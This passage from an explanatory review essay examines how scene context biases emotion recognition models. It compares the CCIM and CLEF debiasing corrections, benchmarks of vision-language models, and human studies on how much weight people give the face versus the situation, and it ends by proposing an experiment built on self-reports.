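*Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing* proposes a different correction, called CLEF. It trains an additional network on pictures with the labelled person blacked out, so that this network learns what the setting alone suggests. CLEF then computes two scores for each emotion and subtracts one from the other:

corrected score = log σ(setting score + ordinary score) − log σ(setting score + constant)

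Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The constant stands for a model that has received no picture. Suppose the constant is zero, and the setting alone gives "happy" a score of 2 and "sad" a score of −2.

| Guest | Ordinary scores, happy / sad | Corrected scores, happy / sad | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly glum | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.05 / 0.26 | sad |
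| Mild smile | 1.0 / 0.2 | 0.08 / 0.17 | sad |
| Broad smile | 3.0 / −2.0 | 0.12 / −1.89 | happy |

Unlike CCIM, CLEF uses the setting of the particular picture, so it corrects more when that setting more strongly predicts an emotion. In this example, the corrected score for "happy" cannot exceed 0.13 because the balloons already predicted happiness. That helps with the glum guest but causes CLEF to label a mildly happy guest as sad.

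Even without the labelled person, the setting network chose the right emotion for 62.9% of the CAER-S test images, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven emotions. Other people in the picture remained visible, so their faces may have helped, as may any overlap between training and test scenes. On EMOTIC, the network's mAP was 19.6%, well below that of the full models.

The table shows how four existing models performed on EMOTIC with each correction.

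| Model | All emotions: alone | With CCIM | With CLEF | Sadness: alone | With CCIM | With CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOT-Net | 27.9% | 30.9% | 31.7% | 18.7% | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| GCN-CNN | 28.2% | 31.7% | 32.2% | 23.9% | 22.1% | 33.3% |
| CAER-Net | 23.9% | 26.5% | 27.4% | 17.8% | 13.2% | 23.1% |
| EmotiCon | 35.3% | 39.1% | 38.1% | 40.3% | 45.6% | 45.3% |

Across all models in each study, CCIM raised mAP on EMOTIC by 2.7–3.9 points, and CLEF raised it by 2.8–4.0. On CAER-S, CCIM raised accuracy by 1.3–2.5 points, and CLEF raised it by 2.0–3.1. The CLEF paper reports that its method consistently beats CCIM, but it compares them only on EMOT-Net and CAER-Net. With EmotiCon, the strongest of the four models, CCIM scored higher than CLEF on both datasets.

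In the example of the guest at the party, the relevant label is sadness. CCIM lowered the score for sadness in three of the four models, while CLEF raised it in all four. Yang and colleagues, who proposed CCIM, suggest that it overcorrects for emotions with few examples.

### Whether the gains come from less bias

Much of the improvement comes from one category, "anticipation". Both methods raised its score by 29–37 points, to between 82% and 95%. Because mAP averages 26 categories, this increase accounts for 29% to 54% of the total gain, depending on the model and method. Kosti and colleagues reported 58.6% for the same category, and a study from 2026 found 58.3%. There is no obvious reason why correcting for misleading scenes should help this category so much more than sadness or fear, so a difference in training or scoring may be involved.

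A bigger difficulty is that the test images come from the same collections as the training images, with the same ties between places and emotions, and EMOTIC's annotators saw the scene when they labeled the emotions. A model that stopped relying on the setting would probably do worse on such images, as the action classifier trained on cut-out people did on ordinary videos. Higher scores may therefore mean that the models have become better at using the setting, not that they rely on it less. Neither study separately reports accuracy for sad people in cheerful places, which would help distinguish these two explanations.

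*A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (2026) tested whether such corrections still help a model with a stronger scene encoder. It combined a small network for the person and CLIP for the full picture, then added simplified versions of both methods.

| Model | mAP on EMOTIC |
|---|---|
| Person network and CLIP | 34.52% |
| With simplified CCIM | 34.04% |
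| With simplified CLEF | 34.42% |

Neither correction helped. The researchers suggest that the corrections may remove information from CLIP's output that the model needs. They did not repeat the runs, so differences this small could be due to chance, and the full methods might do better. Still, the result fits the idea that the original gains came partly from adding scene information, which a model with CLIP already has.

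### Newer models

In *Beyond Emotion Recognition*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models that write answers. They used MTMEUR, a set of 1,451 stock videos with 5,101 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o drafted and people checked. Human volunteers answered 96.2% correctly, while the best existing model, Qwen2-VL, got 71.2% right.

One of the errors Hu and colleagues analyse resembles the party photograph. Asked about the mood during a family performance, the model chose an answer describing a lively, somewhat chaotic scene. They attribute this to bright, festive decorations in the background. This is a single case, and they do not report how often such errors occur. The question also concerned the mood of the whole scene rather than one person's feelings, and the wrong option mentioned the decor, which may have made the model more likely to choose it.

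In the same study, Hu and colleagues found that describing the setting helped slightly. Their system used separate prompts to make Qwen2-VL describe the background, the people and the events before it answered. Accuracy was 72.9% with all three descriptions, 71.3% without the description of the background and 71.8% without the description of the people. These differences are small, and the model could still see the background in the video, but they give no reason to think that models would do better by ignoring it.

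A model may also wrongly answer "happy" for reasons unrelated to the background. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* that vision-language models tend to replace rare emotions with common ones, and trace this to the uneven mix of emotions in their training data. Such a model might call the tearful guest happy even in front of a bare wall. Comparing its answers with and without the balloons would distinguish this bias from a background shortcut.

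Models can also err by giving context too little weight. *VIBE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser, 2025) describes a video of a man who smiles with tears in his eyes and a slumped posture while his partner, in a hospital gown, comforts him. The model InternVL2 identified the smile but took it as a sign of joy. The researchers built 994 questions in which a model must choose between two interpretations of a visible cue, and people were 17.2% more accurate than the best model. The researchers selected videos that models had found difficult, so this gap can't be generalized to ordinary videos. But it does show that removing context from a model's judgement would also cause errors.

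### How much weight the face should get

*Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (Han and Gratch, 2025) measured how people weigh the face against the situation when judging emotion. It used 100 seven-second videos, each showing a player learning the outcome of a game in which two people either share a pot of lottery tickets or try to steal it. Some annotators saw only the face, some read only a description of the game and its outcome, and some had both.

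When the face was highly expressive, 82% of the judgements based on both face and situation were closer to those based on the face alone than to those based on the situation alone. When the face was least expressive, face and situation had about equal influence. This agrees with the experiments on ambiguous faces.

A standard model of such judgements combines the two sources by Bayes' rule. Han and Gratch added a weight w, which rises from 0.5 to 1 as the face becomes more expressive:

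standard: P(emotion | face, situation) ∝ P(emotion | face) × P(emotion | situation) / P(emotion)

adjusted: P(emotion | face, situation) ∝ P(emotion | face)^w × P(emotion | situation)^(1−w) / P(emotion)

Suppose the face alone suggests sadness with 80% probability, the situation alone suggests happiness with 90%, and both emotions are equally common. The standard formula gives a 31% probability of sadness. The adjusted formula gives 74% with w = 0.9, for a very expressive face, and 40% with w = 0.5.

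The adjusted formula predicted people's judgements better, raising the correlation for how positive or negative the emotion seemed from 0.74 to 0.87. Some of this gain may be unrelated to how expressive the faces were. The two exponents always add up to 1, instead of 2 as in the standard formula, which generally makes predictions less extreme when face and situation point to the same emotion. Testing a version with the same w for all faces would show how much of the gain depends on expressiveness.

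Han and Gratch then gave GPT-4o mini four frames from each video and asked it to judge the face, then the outcome, then both together. In one version, they also gave it a score for how expressive the face was and told it to rely more on the face when the score was high.

| GPT-4o mini's judgement | Correlation with people, positive or negative | Correlation with people, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| From the face only | 0.20 | 0.51 |
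| From face and outcome | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| From face and outcome, with expressiveness score | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Giving GPT-4o mini the outcome helped, and so did giving it a score for when to trust the face. The improvement in the last row suggests that the model did not already weigh the face and the outcome as people do. However, the context was a written description of an event that caused the emotion, which is much better evidence than balloons on a wall. The score came from separate software, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4o mini can judge without help when a face is clear enough to rely on.

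### Hiding the face

*Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on clips with missing information. Its benchmark, MIME, covers seven emotions and has 2,000 clips in seven groups. In some groups the researchers blurred facial details or degraded the face more severely, and in others they removed the sound or the whole picture.

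| Accuracy | Everything available | Face severely degraded | Face severely degraded, no sound | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 51.1% | 48.1% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 48.1% | 40.3% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.1% | 49.4% | 48.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.1% | 36.9% | 44.3% | 50.0% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that posture and scene compensate for a degraded face. The third column supports this, since the models had little other information and still did far better than the 14% expected from guessing. But GPT-5 mini was most accurate with no picture and only about half as accurate with everything available. The groups probably contain different clips, some easier than others, so a difference between columns does not measure the effect of hiding the face.

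The researchers never changed the background, so the results cannot show whether it misled the models either. They are relevant, though, to the idea that models replace rare emotions with common ones. The clips were balanced across the seven emotions, and Gemini labelled 68% of the neutral people correctly. Its combined score for that label, which also penalises false answers, implies that only about 29% of its "neutral" answers were right. For "happy", about 65% were. Gemini's default answer on these clips was therefore "neutral" rather than "happy", so a general preference for common labels may not be enough to explain why a model calls a sad party guest happy.

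### A test with the person's own report

A decisive experiment would show the same expression in a cheerful, a neutral and a sad setting, and collect four kinds of label for each picture:

| Source of the label | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The person in the picture | What they felt, as far as they know and are willing to say |
| Viewers of the face alone | What the expression conveys |
| Viewers of the setting alone | What people expect in such a place |
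| Viewers of both | How people combine the two |

Suppose viewers see a tearful person in a cheerful setting and in a sad one. They call the person happy 10% of the time in the first and 2% in the second, while a model does so 60% and 5% of the time. The setting shifts the model's answers by 55 percentage points and the viewers' by 8, so the model gives it far more weight. If the shifts were equal, the model would be copying human judgement, and we would need reports from the people shown to tell whether that judgement was sound.

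Suitable self-reports are difficult to obtain. If a researcher pastes a face onto a new background, the person's report still describes how they felt in the original situation, and an actor's report is of little use for interpreting a posed expression. Researchers could instead assign volunteers at random to a decorated, plain or gloomy room, show them a sad or cheerful film, record their faces and ask how they feel. Researchers could then compare recordings in which viewers who saw only the face perceived the same emotion. Random assignment would remove the usual link between happy events and festive rooms. If the room itself changed someone's mood, their report should reflect it.

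Several studies have parts of this design, though the two described here tested people rather than models. *Early Influence of Emotional Scenes on the Encoding of Fearful Expressions* showed people fearful faces of three intensities in fearful, neutral and happy scenes. Participants recognised the fear most often in fearful scenes, and more often when the expression was stronger. *An examination of the Kuleshov effect using still photographs* describes an experiment with film sequences that cut from an actor's face to what the actor was looking at and back. Viewers tended to see in the face whichever emotion matched the object or event, such as sadness or desire.

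Han and Gratch come closest. They use separate labels for face, situation and both, and test a model on the same videos. The labels cover only what observers perceived. As a next step, they propose comparing these perceptions with the players' own reports. They mention research suggesting that observers who know the context can match such reports accurately.
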